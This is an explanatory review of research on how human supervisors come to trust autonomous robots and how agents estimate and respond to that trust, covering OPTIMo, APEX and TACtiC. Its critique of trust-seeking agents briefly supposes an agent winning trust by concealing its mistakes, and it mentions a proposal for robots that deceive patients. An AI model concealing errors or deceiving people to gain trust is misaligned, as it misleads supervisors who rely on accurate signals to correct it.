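# How autonomous agents earn and use the trust of human supervisors

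## What trust between a human supervisor and an autonomous agent means

An autonomous agent is a robot or program that chooses and carries out actions by itself within a task. A driver whose car keeps itself in its lane is supervising one. While the software steers, the driver watches the road and can take the wheel at any moment, a decision that depends partly on how far they trust the software. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016), a doctoral thesis in computer science, describes a driver trying this feature in a new car. The driver is nervous at first and grows more confident as the car holds the road. Then another vehicle closes in aggressively from the left, and the car swerves right to make room. The startled driver switches the automation off until the other motorist has gone. The driver lost trust in the car even though it did its job and both vehicles stayed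 safe throughout.

### The supervisor-worker arrangement

Xu calls the driver and the car a supervisor-worker team. By default, the agent is in control, turning images or other sensor readings into commands for the motors or steering. The supervisor watches the result and can also send commands, which a switch always gives priority over the agent's. The robot carries out the supervisor's commands without evaluating them. Xu also assumes that the person and the agent are working towards the same goals.

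A supervisor intervenes by overriding the agent or taking over from it. Interventions do not always signal distrust. The agent may be working badly, or it may have met conditions it was not programmed for. For example, when a drone cannot make headway against a strong wind, the operator may steer it towards its target in a zigzag. The supervisor may also have changed the goal and be showing the agent what to do instead, in which case the agent would be wrong to count the intervention as lost trust.

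Supervisors differ in how directly they control an agent. A drone operator may briefly fly the aircraft by hand, set waypoints or only name a destination, and engineers have called all of these "supervisory control". Xu chose direct, low-level control because it gives the agent a continuous stream of signals from the person that it can use to try to estimate trust during the work.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

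Many studies of robots borrow their definition of trust from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that drew on psychology, sociology and the study of organisations. The review defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose.

The definition of trust that Lee and See found most widely cited, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Some authors use the word for the risky act itself. Lee and See object that people act for many reasons besides trust, such as workload and confidence in their own skill, so defining trust as behaviour confuses its effect with the effects of these other factors. They define trust as an attitude shaped by beliefs about the machine. The attitude shapes an intention, which becomes behaviour if circumstances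 permit. That behaviour is reliance, which means the supervisor lets the agent act instead of checking, stopping or replacing it.

Trustworthiness, by contrast, is how well the agent actually performs and serves the supervisor's goals, whatever anyone believes. Supervisors cannot observe it directly. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop of human factors specialists, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) noted that operators act on the trustworthiness they perceive, which may differ from the agent's actual trustworthiness.

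In ordinary work, trust, trustworthiness and reliance often don't match. A plant operator may trust an automatic pump controller but still read its gauges every hour because the site rules require it. A warehouse supervisor may doubt a robot but leave it alone because another job needs their full attention. A company may own a machine that rarely fails but that nobody uses because setting it up takes longer than doing the job by hand. Inferring trust from reliance would give the wrong answer for the operator and the warehouse supervisor, and the idle machine's disuse doesn't show whether the staff trust it.

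Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, put numbers on the busy supervisor. Eleven students watched a simulated robot collect items from grocery shelves while they also had to keep a cursor inside a moving ball on a second screen. When the robot set out to fetch an item, they could let it try or take over with a joystick. They rated their trust after each attempt, on an 11-point scale. From these data the researchers fitted a formula for the probability that a participant would rely on the robot. For an item behind an obstacle it reads:

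P(rely) = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.20T + 0.40G − 2.7))

Here T is trust and G is engagement in the ball game, estimated from performance on a scale from 0 to 10. With trust fixed at 5, the formula gives a 57 per cent chance of reliance when engagement is 5 and 87 per cent when it is 9. For items with a clear path, the corresponding formula puts reliance above 97 per cent even at zero trust. That figure is an extrapolation, since average trust ratings stayed between 5 and about 7.4, and eleven people are too few to estimate the coefficients precisely. Still, an agent that took every attempt without intervention as a sign of confidence would often be wrong, because the supervisor was busy or the task was easy.

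### Over-trust and under-trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches the agent's actual ability on the task at hand. It is called over-trust when it exceeds that ability and under-trust when it falls short. Lee and See also describe trust by its resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust reflects differences in ability. A supervisor who gives a mediocre agent and an excellent one almost the same trust has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A driver whose trust is specific might rely on lane-keeping on a dry motorway but take the wheel in snow. Xu gives the example of a vacuuming robot whose owner may trust it to clean the floor but would hardly trust it to open the door and greet guests.

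Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguish misuse of automation from disuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads people to monitor the automation poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that could have helped. They say false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that these multiply when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. If a fault is present in one check in a thousand, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds on one healthy check in a hundred, about ten alarms in eleven will be false, and operators who stop heeding them are responding to experience. Parasuraman and Riley therefore hold designers and managers partly responsible. They use the term "abuse" for automating a function without due regard for the effects on the people who work with it, and say that abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

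Lee and See collected cases from industry and transport. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted their autopilot and failed to take control even as it crashed the plane. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, on the other hand, some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost some of the benefit of the equipment. Similarly, *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes how a driver who under-trusts an automated car keeps control of it even where the automation would drive more safely and efficiently.

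Outside such clear cases, over-trust is hard to tell from sensible reliance. Experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), which Lee and See review, found that people who had several tasks to manage missed failures of highly reliable automation. In an earlier study by Thackray and Touchstone (1989), people whose only task was to watch caught almost all failures. Repeating the multi-task experiment with experienced pilots, and with rarer faults, gave the same result. This looks like over-trust, but the psychologist Neville Moray proposed another explanation. Failures are rare and watching takes time from other tasks, so a busy person who checks the machine only occasionally may be dividing their attention about as well as anyone could. If Moray is right, a missed failure is weak evidence of over-trust by itself. One would also need to know how often the agent fails, how much harm a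 failure does and what else the supervisor had to do.

Under-trust is easier to demonstrate where person and machine can be compared directly. Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993) gave participants automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did, but the participants had more confidence in themselves than in the automation.

### Trust in ability and trust in intentions

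A supervisor can consider an agent competent and still wonder whose interests it serves. For example, the driver of an automated car might wonder whether it would put its passengers first in a collision. Xu cites research in which people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people, but preferred to ride in cars that protect passengers at all costs.

Lee and See distinguish three grounds for trust: performance (what the automation does), process (how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). Purpose plays the role that loyalty and goodwill play between people. Lee and See argue that automation has no intentions of its own and reflects those of its designers, so trusting a machine's purpose largely means trusting the people who made it. They add that users may still attribute motives to a machine, especially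 if it talks.

Xu observed in 2016 that the vast majority of research on human-robot trust dealt with the robot's performance, and *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, 2021) also found less work on whether people regard a robot as sincere and ethical. Xu mentions an exception, a proposal by Arkin and colleagues for robots that deceive people, for instance to get a patient with Alzheimer's disease to accept treatment, but that work was purely theoretical at the time. In Xu's own experiments, participants were assured in the instructions that the robots were programmed to be subservient and non-adversarial.

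Xu made this choice because ability is easier to model mathematically, but the choice also limits what the results can show. If participants take good intentions for granted, changes in their trust concern only competence. The experiment cannot show whether they would notice an agent whose goals differed from theirs, or what they would do once they suspected it. This limitation matters most for research into trust-seeking agents, which estimate their supervisor's trust and change their behaviour to gain or regain it. Such an agent could win trust by driving better or by concealing its mistakes, and a participant who has just heard that the robot is on their side has little reason to look for concealment.

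### From control rooms to robots

The research began with industrial plants, aircraft and remotely operated machines. In the 1960s the engineers Ferrell and Sheridan compared a person working through a computer to a manager working through staff. The person gives general instructions, and the computer turns them into detailed actions and reports back in summary. Sheridan and Hennessy later divided the supervisor's work into a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the experience to plan better. Their simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors. They expected an operator who didn't trust the computer to spend much time checking low-level functions and, beyond some point, to prefer doing the job alone. They also cited evidence that relative novices gave a task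 to a computer even when they could easily have seen that they did it better and faster themselves.

Bonnie Muir began laboratory research on operators' trust in automation in the 1980s. In two experiments with a simulated pasteurising plant, Muir and Moray (1996) found that operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even if it did not affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not beyond that component. Operators used the automation they trusted and preferred manual control where they did not trust it. The more they trusted the automation, the less they monitored it.

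Muir and Moray also reported that, in those experiments, trust began as faith in the machine and only later depended on its observed behaviour, but that order has not appeared in replications with the same kind of plant.

John Lee, working with Moray on a similar simulated plant, studied how operators' trust changed through faults and repairs. Most of the loss of trust came immediately after a fault. Trust then recovered slowly, and did not return fully even after reliability improved. Operators tended to choose manual control when they had little trust in the system and a lot of confidence in their own skill.

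Lee and See combine these findings into a feedback loop. The supervisor sees how the agent performs and adjusts their trust, which influences whether they rely on the agent or intervene. That choice then affects what they can observe next. Someone who always works by hand has little chance to find out that the agent has improved, so low trust tends to stay low. A supervisor who trusts the agent highly checks it less often and may miss faults that should lower their trust. Two operators who begin with slightly different attitudes to the same machine can end up with one running everything on automatic and the other running everything by hand.

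The controllers in those plants could not sense what their operators thought of them. Lee and See point out that two people each know that the other is judging them and behave accordingly, whereas trust in machines had no such symmetry. Trust-seeking agents restore part of this symmetry, and Xu models them on a junior assistant who notices that the lead engineer has stopped delegating work, infers that trust has fallen and tries to do better. A robot designed this way treats each intervention both as a demonstration of how the supervisor wants the task done and as evidence of how much the supervisor trusts it. It uses that evidence to choose its next action.

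## How an agent estimates its supervisor's trust

An agent that responds to its supervisor's trust needs a running estimate of that trust. No sensor measures trust directly, so the agent has to infer it from what the person reports, what they do or how their body reacts. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts the measures used in published experiments into the same three categories. Researchers can analyse such data after an experiment ends, but an agent has to update its estimate every few seconds during the work, for one particular person, without getting in their way.

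### Asking the supervisor

Bonnie Muir also wrote a trust questionnaire that researchers still use. In a four-question version, people rate how far they can predict the robot's behaviour from moment to moment, how far they can count on it to do its job, how much faith they have that it will cope with similar situations in future, and how much they trust it overall. In *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021), participants could monitor a robot or earn points by labelling pictures. After each of ten rounds, they learned whether the robot had reached its goal and answered the four questions on a scale from 0 to 10. The average of their answers, divided by 10, served as the measure of their trust.

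Only the last question is about trust itself. The first is about predictability, so a supervisor answering honestly would give a high rating to a robot that always fails at the same doorway.

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* uses a longer questionnaire with twelve items. People's answers to the twelve agreed closely with one another, but this does not show that the answers match what people do. Rezaei Khavas warns that participants may adjust their answers to what the experimenter seems to want, and that people report more trust in a robot than they would show with something at stake. Most studies also ask only once, at the end. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, call this a snapshot, because two people can give the same rating while one is gaining trust and the other is losing it.

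Xu wanted a rating every minute or so, so the questionnaire was cut to one question about how much the participant trusted the robot's performance at that moment. Participants answered by setting a slider that ran from no trust to complete trust, with no tick marks. One participant found this range far too broad for the small changes he felt, so Xu added five labelled points in later studies, accepting that they might distort the scale.

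Between ratings, participants in the later studies pressed gamepad buttons for "trust gained", "trust lost" or "trust unchanged", with a prompt every five to ten seconds. Desai and Yanco had earlier collected similar reports from people operating search-and-rescue robots and added them (+1, −1 or 0) into a running total. Pressing a button is quick, but people sometimes press the wrong one, and several of Xu's participants found it hard to resist pressing "gained" or "lost" when prompted. Each mistaken press affects every later value of a running total. The prompts also distract people from supervising.

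### What moved reported trust

Xu looked for measurements a robot could record by itself to predict these ratings. The robot in both experiments was a simulated drone whose software used a camera to follow roads or coastlines while the participant watched and could steer.

Thirty people took part in the first experiment, in sessions of less than a minute. In some sessions the study program degraded the software's vision for ten seconds. Average trust fell when the robot started badly or failed halfway along a road for no visible reason, but rose slightly when it failed at a junction. The instructions had explained that the software could not choose between roads, and participants apparently did not blame it for a limitation they knew about. The rise is weak evidence, since the junction sessions did not differ significantly from sessions without a failure. They did differ significantly from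 the sessions with an unexplained fault, so the effect of the same ten seconds of bad vision on trust depended on where it happened.

In the same experiment, participants' backgrounds, attitudes and opinions were more closely related to changes in their trust than the recorded events were. Xu's regression began with 52 candidate factors and kept 22, of which 13 were survey answers about the person or the experiment as a whole. With only 30 participants, a regression with that many personal factors can fit individuals partly by chance, so this result is tentative.

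The second experiment gave firmer support. Twenty-one roboticists from seven Canadian universities each supervised ten recorded sessions of about a minute, with no tampering, and rated their trust after each one. Xu then tested which factors the ratings depended on, using the F statistic, which compares the variation a factor accounts for with the variation left over. A value near 1 means the factor explains almost nothing. F was 17.4 for the participant's identity and 76.2 for the share of time spent intervening. For the robot's failure rate, the share of camera frames in which it found no boundary to follow, F was 3.02, which missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.08).

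Rezaei Khavas, drawing on an earlier meta-analysis, ranks the factors in the opposite order, with the robot's qualities mattering most and the person's least. The two findings may be compatible. The roboticists all worked with the same software, so its quality could not vary much, whereas experiments that compare a good robot with a bad one create a large difference in quality.

The failure count could also miss mistakes. If the software followed the wrong shoreline with high confidence, it would have recorded no failures, even though the person watching could see the mistake and take over.

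Participants also flew the same routes twice. They intervened about as often the second time, but their trust ratings had changed. An agent that looked only at the latest interventions would have missed this change, so Xu needed a model in which current trust depends on earlier trust.

### Predicting trust, then correcting the prediction

Xu and Gregory Dudek, Xu's thesis adviser, built OPTIMo (Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model), which Xu's 2016 thesis describes in full. OPTIMo divides the work into short windows, usually three seconds long. For each window, it calculates a belief, which assigns a probability to each of 300 levels of trust between 0 and 1. With a new supervisor, all levels start equally probable.

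The first step predicts the new trust level from the old one and the robot's performance:

m = t₀ + a + b·p₁ + c·(p₁ − p₀)

P(t₁ | t₀, p₀, p₁) = N(t₁; m, σ) / [Φ(1; m, σ) − Φ(0; m, σ)]

Here t₀ and p₀ are trust and the robot's performance in the previous window, and t₁ and p₁ are the same quantities in the present one. The steady drift a, the weight b of current performance and the weight c of a change in performance differ from person to person. Adding the drift and the two weighted terms to t₀ gives m, the level the new trust should be near. N is a bell curve centred on m with standard deviation σ, which Xu set at 0.005, and Φ(x; m, σ) is the area under that curve to the left of x. Dividing by the difference between the two areas keeps trust between 0 and 1.

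The thesis defines p inconsistently. In one passage, p is the share of camera frames in which the software failed to produce a command, which would make 1 the worst score. In the thesis's fitted example, 1 means good performance and 0 means failure, and the numbers work only with that meaning. Here, p therefore means the share of frames in which the software produced a command.

In that example, which describes one participant, a is −0.0089, b is 0.0153 and c is 0.0029. Trust rises by 0.0064 in each window while the robot works well. It falls by 0.0118 in the window where the robot first fails, then by 0.0089 in each window until the robot recovers. This participant's trust therefore falls about 1.4 times as fast during a continuing failure as it rises while the robot works well.

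The second step corrects the prediction by what the supervisor did. OPTIMo gives the probability of an intervention as

P(i = 1 | t₁, t₀, g) = S(u + v·t₁ + w·(t₁ − t₀) + z·g), where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The variable i is 1 if the supervisor intervened at any point in the window and 0 if not, and g is 1 if there was an outside cause, such as a new target. S turns any number into a probability. The values of u, v, w and z again differ from person to person: u is the person's general readiness to take over, v is the effect of the trust level, w is the effect of a change in trust, and z is the effect of the outside cause. For the participant in the example, v and w are negative, so low or falling trust makes an intervention more likely.

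Bayes' rule joins the two steps:

new belief in t₁ ∝ Σ P(i | t₁, t₀, g) × P(t₁ | t₀, p₀, p₁) × old belief in t₀

The sum runs over all values of t₀, and ∝ means the results still need scaling to add up to 1. When the supervisor has also pressed a trust button or set the slider, the calculation includes another factor for each. The button factor compares the press with the change in trust and allows for slips. The slider factor compares the reading with the trust level and allows for an error of about 0.1.

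This example uses invented numbers and only three levels of trust to show how the correction works. Suppose that after the prediction step, trust is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and that the supervisor intervenes at those levels with probability 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, respectively.

| Trust level | Belief before | Chance of intervention | Belief after an intervention | Belief after none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
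| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Expected trust | 0.50 | | 0.35 | 0.60 |

The fourth column is each belief multiplied by the chance of an intervention and divided by the total, 0.4. Expected trust falls from 0.50 to 0.35 after an intervention and rises to 0.60 if the supervisor leaves the robot alone. A window without an intervention is therefore also evidence about trust, and most windows in ordinary work are of this kind.

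### How close the estimates came

Xu later fitted OPTIMo to 46 people, mostly graduate students in robotics, and compared its estimates with their slider ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square error (a typical gap that gives extra weight to large misses) was 0.08 in the training sessions used to fit each person's parameters. It was 0.14 in later sessions, some of them with robots that slowed down when estimated trust fell. Twelve participants then rode in a self-driving research car. With the parameters from their drone sessions, the error rose to 0.21. Xu suspects that sitting in a vehicle worth more than a million dollars made people more cautious. Many were visibly stressed during the practice run and kept to 2 to 6 km/h for most of it.

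An earlier test on the 21 roboticists gave OPTIMo an error of 0.16 with three-second windows and 0.12 with session-long windows. For comparison, Xu ran a regression like the one Lee and Moray had used for their simulated plant, with one formula for everybody. Its error was 0.14, slightly better than OPTIMo's with three-second windows, but it used an outside measure of the robot's accuracy that a working robot seldom has.

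These errors look small partly because people differ so much from one another. If a supervisor's ratings always stay near 0.7, a constant guess of 0.7 will always be close, even though it ignores every event. Xu did not test the models against such a guess. OPTIMo's estimates correlated with the ratings to a statistically significant degree for only a third of the roboticists. Each roboticist had only five ratings to compare, too few to detect anything but a strong correlation, so the result doesn't rule out that the model followed the others' ratings too.

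The fitted example also gives reason to doubt that t measures trust from second to second. For that participant, a drop in t of 0.004 makes an intervention almost certain, even from complete trust. Nobody could report a change that small, and OPTIMo allows for an error 25 times as large in a slider reading. On that timescale, t is whatever quantity makes the equations fit the person's behaviour. The case for calling it trust is that it roughly agrees with ratings taken a minute or more apart.

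### Interventions that do not show distrust

Much of OPTIMo's information comes from the link between taking over and losing trust, and conditions in the experiments made that link more likely. Participants earned points for following the boundary, but only a tenth as fast while they were steering. They could also enter their final score on a public leaderboard, so they had a reason to leave the robot alone unless it annoyed them. A supervisor who loses nothing by steering may take over more freely, and each intervention would then be weaker evidence of lost trust.

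The model handles a change of goal best, through the variable g. If a new target makes an intervention 90 per cent likely at every level of trust, the intervention carries no information about trust, and the expected level in the illustration above would stay at 0.50. But Xu had fixed in advance the places where the drone's targets changed, so the software could set g correctly. In other settings, an intervention may be the first sign of a new goal, and the software would still have g set to 0.

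Interventions made out of habit are harder to interpret. Several participants kept intervening even though the robot was tracking very well. The personal term u can account for this. For someone whose chances of intervening are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 at the three trust levels, an intervention lowers expected trust only from 0.50 to about 0.48. But a person who likes to steer and a person who steadily distrusts the robot can leave the same record of interventions. Only their own reports can distinguish them, so the agent has to ask how much they trust it, at least at the start.

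OPTIMo has no term for boredom, and its experiments were unlikely to reveal a need for one because the sessions lasted only a minute or two and had a running score to hold people's attention. A bored supervisor might take the controls for something to do, which would look like distrust, or stop watching, which would look like trust, as it would with the busy supervisors in Mangalindan and Srivastava's grocery experiment. Suppose the person in the illustration looks at the robot only half the time, which halves each probability of intervention. An uneventful window should then raise expected trust to 0.54. An agent that assumes full attention will estimate 0.60 and repeat the mistake in every uneventful window that follows.

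Supervisors also intervene to teach. Xu's software adjusted its settings to imitate the person's steering, and the instructions encouraged people to use this feature. In one participant's sessions, which the thesis describes in detail, most interventions trained the robot on each new target, and only a few were reactions to poor tracking. One rider in the car trial reported that trust grew with practice at teaching the agent quickly, so in this case interventions came with rising trust. OPTIMo can correct its estimate if the supervisor presses "trust gained" after the lesson, but this again depends on the person reporting it.

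### Estimates from the robot's record and the supervisor's body

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes a robot that uses a running estimate of trust to choose its actions. Guo and Yang simplified the estimate. Their model uses the robot's successes and failures and any ratings the person gives, but not interventions. It keeps two totals, α and β, and expected trust is α / (α + β). Each success adds wₛ to α and each failure adds w_f to β, with both amounts set for the individual person.

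For most people w_f is the larger. With wₛ = 20 and w_f = 50, values that Guo and Yang use in an illustration, a supervisor with α = 100 and β = 50 has an expected trust of 0.67. A success lifts it to 0.71 and a failure cuts it to 0.50. As the totals grow, single events matter less and trust settles at

r·wₛ / (r·wₛ + (1 − r)·w_f)

where r is the robot's reliability. With the same weights, trust in a robot that succeeds nine times in ten settles at 0.78. If trust and reliability share a scale, this supervisor will go on under-trusting the robot however long they work together.

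Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who steered four simulated drones, checked the pictures for threats with the help of the drones' alerts, and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Its error in predicting the ratings was 0.072, against 0.139 for OPTIMo on the same data. That version of OPTIMo had no data on interventions, which had predicted trust best in Xu's study. Still, the test shows that a plain record of successes and failures can predict trust well when each trial has a clear outcome. The ratings fell into three patterns, which the researchers named the Bayesian decision maker, the oscillator and the disbeliever.

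Other researchers estimate trust from bodily signals, which can be recorded continuously without any effort from the supervisor. In *PPTP* (Guo, Fan and colleagues, 2025), 30 people took turns with a robot arm to stack blocks while sensors recorded their heartbeat, skin conductance and shoulder muscle activity. The participants answered Muir's questions after each block. From the signals and a measure of how steady the stack was, a neural network classified trust as low, medium or high with 81.1 per cent accuracy. On a seven-point scale its accuracy was 74.3 per cent, and most of its mistakes were off by one point. With the stack's steadiness alone, accuracy on the three-level task was 73.1 per cent, so the bodily signals added about eight percentage points.

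It is less clear whether the physiological signals added information about trust. *Trust in automated vehicles*, which sets out criteria for judging trust measures, puts construct validity first, meaning whether a measure captures what it is meant to measure. In the block experiment, participants reported the least trust on the easiest task and the most on the hardest, where they had to work from inverted camera images. Mental workload also rose from the easiest task to the hardest. Effort affects the heart and the skin too, so a network could predict reported trust well by detecting how hard the person was working.

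The labels are also coarse, because Guo and colleagues assumed that trust stayed constant between questionnaires and gave every stretch of signal in between the same score. They do not report how they divided the data between training and testing. If stretches from the same block went into both, the network was tested on data nearly identical to its training data.

Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, used movement instead of bodily signals to estimate trust. Their robot arm helped people mix chemicals while a motion-capture system recorded where the operator's head was pointing, how far the operator moved, how quickly they reacted, and how well their hand kept pace with the arm. Some earlier studies had found that uneasy people move more, and others that they freeze until the robot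 has finished, so Campagna and colleagues let the learning algorithm determine whether each measure indicated more or less trust. Their best classifier was right 84 per cent of the time.

The classifier predicted which of two movements of the arm operators would pick as the one that gave them more trust. Operators had to pick one even if they feared both, so their answers do not show whether trust was high or low. The inputs also included the smoothness and curvature of the arm's path, and the classifier may have got some answers right from those alone, without any information about the operator.

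## Robots that change their behaviour when trust falls

An agent is trust-seeking only if it estimates how much its supervisor trusts it and changes its behaviour in response, to raise that trust. A vacuuming robot that learns to avoid chair legs may gain its owner's trust, but it is not trust-seeking, because it would learn to do so whatever its owner thought of it. *Towards Efficient Collaborations with Trust-Seeking Adaptive Robots*, an early short paper on the idea, accordingly lists better performance, fewer interventions and greater trust as separate aims.

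Seeking trust also differs from pleasing the supervisor. In *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (2024), 15 of 16 people preferred working beside a robot that adapted to their comfort. One of them thought the non-adaptive robot would be more efficient, and three said they would probably switch to it if they had a high target to meet. In the pilot study *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), people trusted a robot that responded to their state more than a neutral one, but there was no reliable difference in how accurately they did the task. The driving-simulator study *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) found that people felt most comfortable beside an automated car that gave way to them, but they also took advantage of its yielding.

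Some later work uses "trust-seeking" more narrowly. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), a "trust-seeking reward" is a bonus for high trust that a robot includes when planning its actions.

### Learning from the supervisor's corrections

Xu and Dudek's robots respond to their supervisor in two ways, one lasting and one temporary. The lasting one is APEX (Adaptive Parameter EXploration), the method by which they learn to imitate the supervisor's steering. The drone's vision software has settings for the kind of boundary to follow (an edge, such as a coastline, or a strip, such as a road), for telling one terrain from another, and for how sharply to turn. When the supervisor takes over, APEX works out what the robot would have done in the latest camera frames under many candidate settings. It scores each candidate by its distance from what the person did:

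cost(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ‖y − A(x, θ, s)‖²

The sum runs over the last n frames. For each frame, y is the supervisor's steering command, and A(x, θ, s) is the command the robot's software would have produced from the image x and its internal state s with the settings θ. A candidate can match a few frames by luck, so APEX also keeps a running total for each one:

C ← γ·C + cost(θ)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much a candidate's past counts. APEX picks the candidate with the lowest total and moves the robot's numerical settings part of the way towards it:

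θ ← θ + α·(θ_best − θ)

In the main drone trial, α was 0.2 and the software processed ten frames a second. With these values, one second of steering by the supervisor moves a setting almost 90 per cent of the way to a fixed target. When the supervisor lets go, APEX stops adjusting the settings and the robot keeps the new ones. Xu assumes that people let go once the robot is steering acceptably.

APEX does not use an estimate of trust. Xu expects it to win trust indirectly, because the robot learns to do the job the way the supervisor wants. Trust gained this way is arguably deserved if the supervisor steers well. But APEX copies a clumsy correction as faithfully as a good one, because its cost formula has no term for where the robot should have gone.

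Fifteen roboticists tested APEX on a simulated drone, in three-minute flights along a highway, a forest path and a winding coastline. They flew with two versions of APEX, with fixed settings tuned by an expert, and by hand. Xu ranked the four methods on coverage, accuracy, software failures, interventions and the participants' preferences. One version of APEX came first overall, followed by the expert's settings, the other version of APEX and manual control, but the differences among the first three were not statistically significant. The expert's settings ranked first on the highway and the forest path. On the coastline, the drone could not keep up with the bends under those settings, however often people intervened, and both versions of APEX ranked higher. Overall, APEX roughly matched an expert's tuning using only the corrections that people made as they flew.

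Seven people then walked beside a wheeled robot on the McGill University campus while it followed a footpath, a lawn and a kerb at set distances. APEX ranked first on all three stretches, but the statistical support was weak.

### Slowing down after a loss of trust

The temporary response is TACtiC (Trust-Aware Conservative Control), which uses OPTIMo's running estimate of trust. When trust falls markedly, the robot slows down and steers more smoothly until trust recovers. Xu chose these changes after studying reports on aggressive driving, where most of the factors behind fatal crashes were speeding, other breaches of limits, and sudden or erratic movements.

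To smooth the steering, TACtiC blends each new command with the previous output:

output = a · (previous output) + (1 − a) · (new command), where a = e^(−Δ/τ)

Δ is the time between commands, and a longer τ makes steering smoother but slower. Xu tried two settings. The last two columns, calculated from the formula, show the share of a sudden steering change that the robot has carried out after half a second and after one second.

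| Setting | Speed | τ | After 0.5 s | After 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly cautious | 80% of normal | 0.5 s | 63% | 86% |
| Strongly cautious | 60% of normal | 1.0 s | 39% | 63% |

Slowing down limits the harm because the robot travels less far in the wrong direction before someone corrects it. The smoothing reduces the jitter that blurred images cause. Xu also intended the robot's hesitation to prompt the supervisor to step in. If they do, APEX learns from their steering. Without that help, a drone following the wrong shoreline will slow down but keep following it.

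The trigger is a quantity that Xu calls the trust shift. Every three seconds, TACtiC compares the latest expected trust with the five estimates before it, which cover the previous 15 seconds:

- if trust has just fallen, shift = latest estimate − highest of the previous five
- if trust has just risen, shift = latest estimate − lowest of the previous five

If the estimate has not changed, the shift keeps its last value. The robot becomes cautious when the shift drops below a negative threshold and returns to normal when the shift exceeds a positive one.

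In an example with invented numbers, the thresholds are −0.05 and +0.04, and the last five estimates were 0.60, 0.61, 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58. A new estimate of 0.56 gives a shift of −0.06, so the robot slows down. If trust then dips to 0.55 and climbs to 0.57, the shift is +0.02 and the robot stays slow. At 0.60 the shift reaches +0.05 and the robot returns to normal speed, although trust is still below its earlier peak. TACtiC therefore responds to falls in trust and ignores its level, so the robot will move at full speed even if the supervisor's trust has been low and steady for an hour.

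The software sets each supervisor's thresholds from their own training sessions. The lower threshold is the median of the most negative shifts from each intervention. The upper threshold is the median of the largest positive shifts between an intervention and the next press of "trust gained". Because the lower threshold is a median, about half of the person's training interventions would have triggered the cautious mode.

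Xu argues that this method does not require knowing why someone intervened, because interventions for reasons such as a change of target reduce trust only slightly and should hardly affect the thresholds. But enough small values can bring down a median. If a supervisor mostly intervenes to point out new targets, the lower threshold could end up near zero, and a trivial dip in trust would then slow the robot.

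### The drone trial

The trial of TACtiC used the same 46 people whose ratings Xu compared with OPTIMo's estimates, all from McGill's School of Computer Science. After a tutorial and five training sessions, each participant flew a simulated drone with each of three agents, in random order. One agent was mildly cautious, one was strongly cautious, and the third, the baseline, used APEX without TACtiC. Participants knew that only some of the agents would react to their trust. The agents were labelled only A, B and C, and the screen did not show when the cautious mode was on.

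The comparison used four measures: the area the drone covered, how often the participant intervened, how much effort the agent seemed to put into collaborating, and how much the participant trusted it. On average, both cautious agents covered more ground than the baseline, needed fewer interventions and seemed more collaborative. The mildly cautious agent was also the most trusted. The differences were not significant on any single measure, so the evidence for TACtiC comes from rankings that combine the measures in pairs.

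The mildly cautious agent ranked first on both pairs of measures. For perceived collaboration and trust, the differences among the three agents were statistically significant (p = 0.003), and a follow-up test showed that the mildly cautious agent was preferred. For coverage and interventions, the differences did not meet the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.061). Xu counted both results as support for TACtiC, accepting a threshold of 0.10 for the second.

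Participants' rankings agreed only modestly, even for the clear result. Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). With one ranking per participant, Xu's test statistics correspond to a W of about 0.13 for collaboration and trust and 0.06 for coverage and interventions. Some participants' task performance improved by over 50 per cent, but Xu picked these out as the cases where the partnership worked exceptionally well.

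Participants trusted the strongly cautious agent least of the three, even though it covered more ground than the baseline on average, with less help. Many recognised that it was trying to cooperate but were frustrated by its extreme slowness and late reactions. An agent that slows down to regain trust can evidently lose more trust by being slow.

The trial had no agent that always flew a little slower and more smoothly, so gentler flying alone might explain the preference for the cautious agents. Several participants praised these agents for their foresight in not turning in and out of every little inlet along the coastline, but smoother steering has that effect whether or not a fall in trust triggers it. Adding an agent that becomes cautious at random moments, for the same total time, could show whether responding to trust matters.

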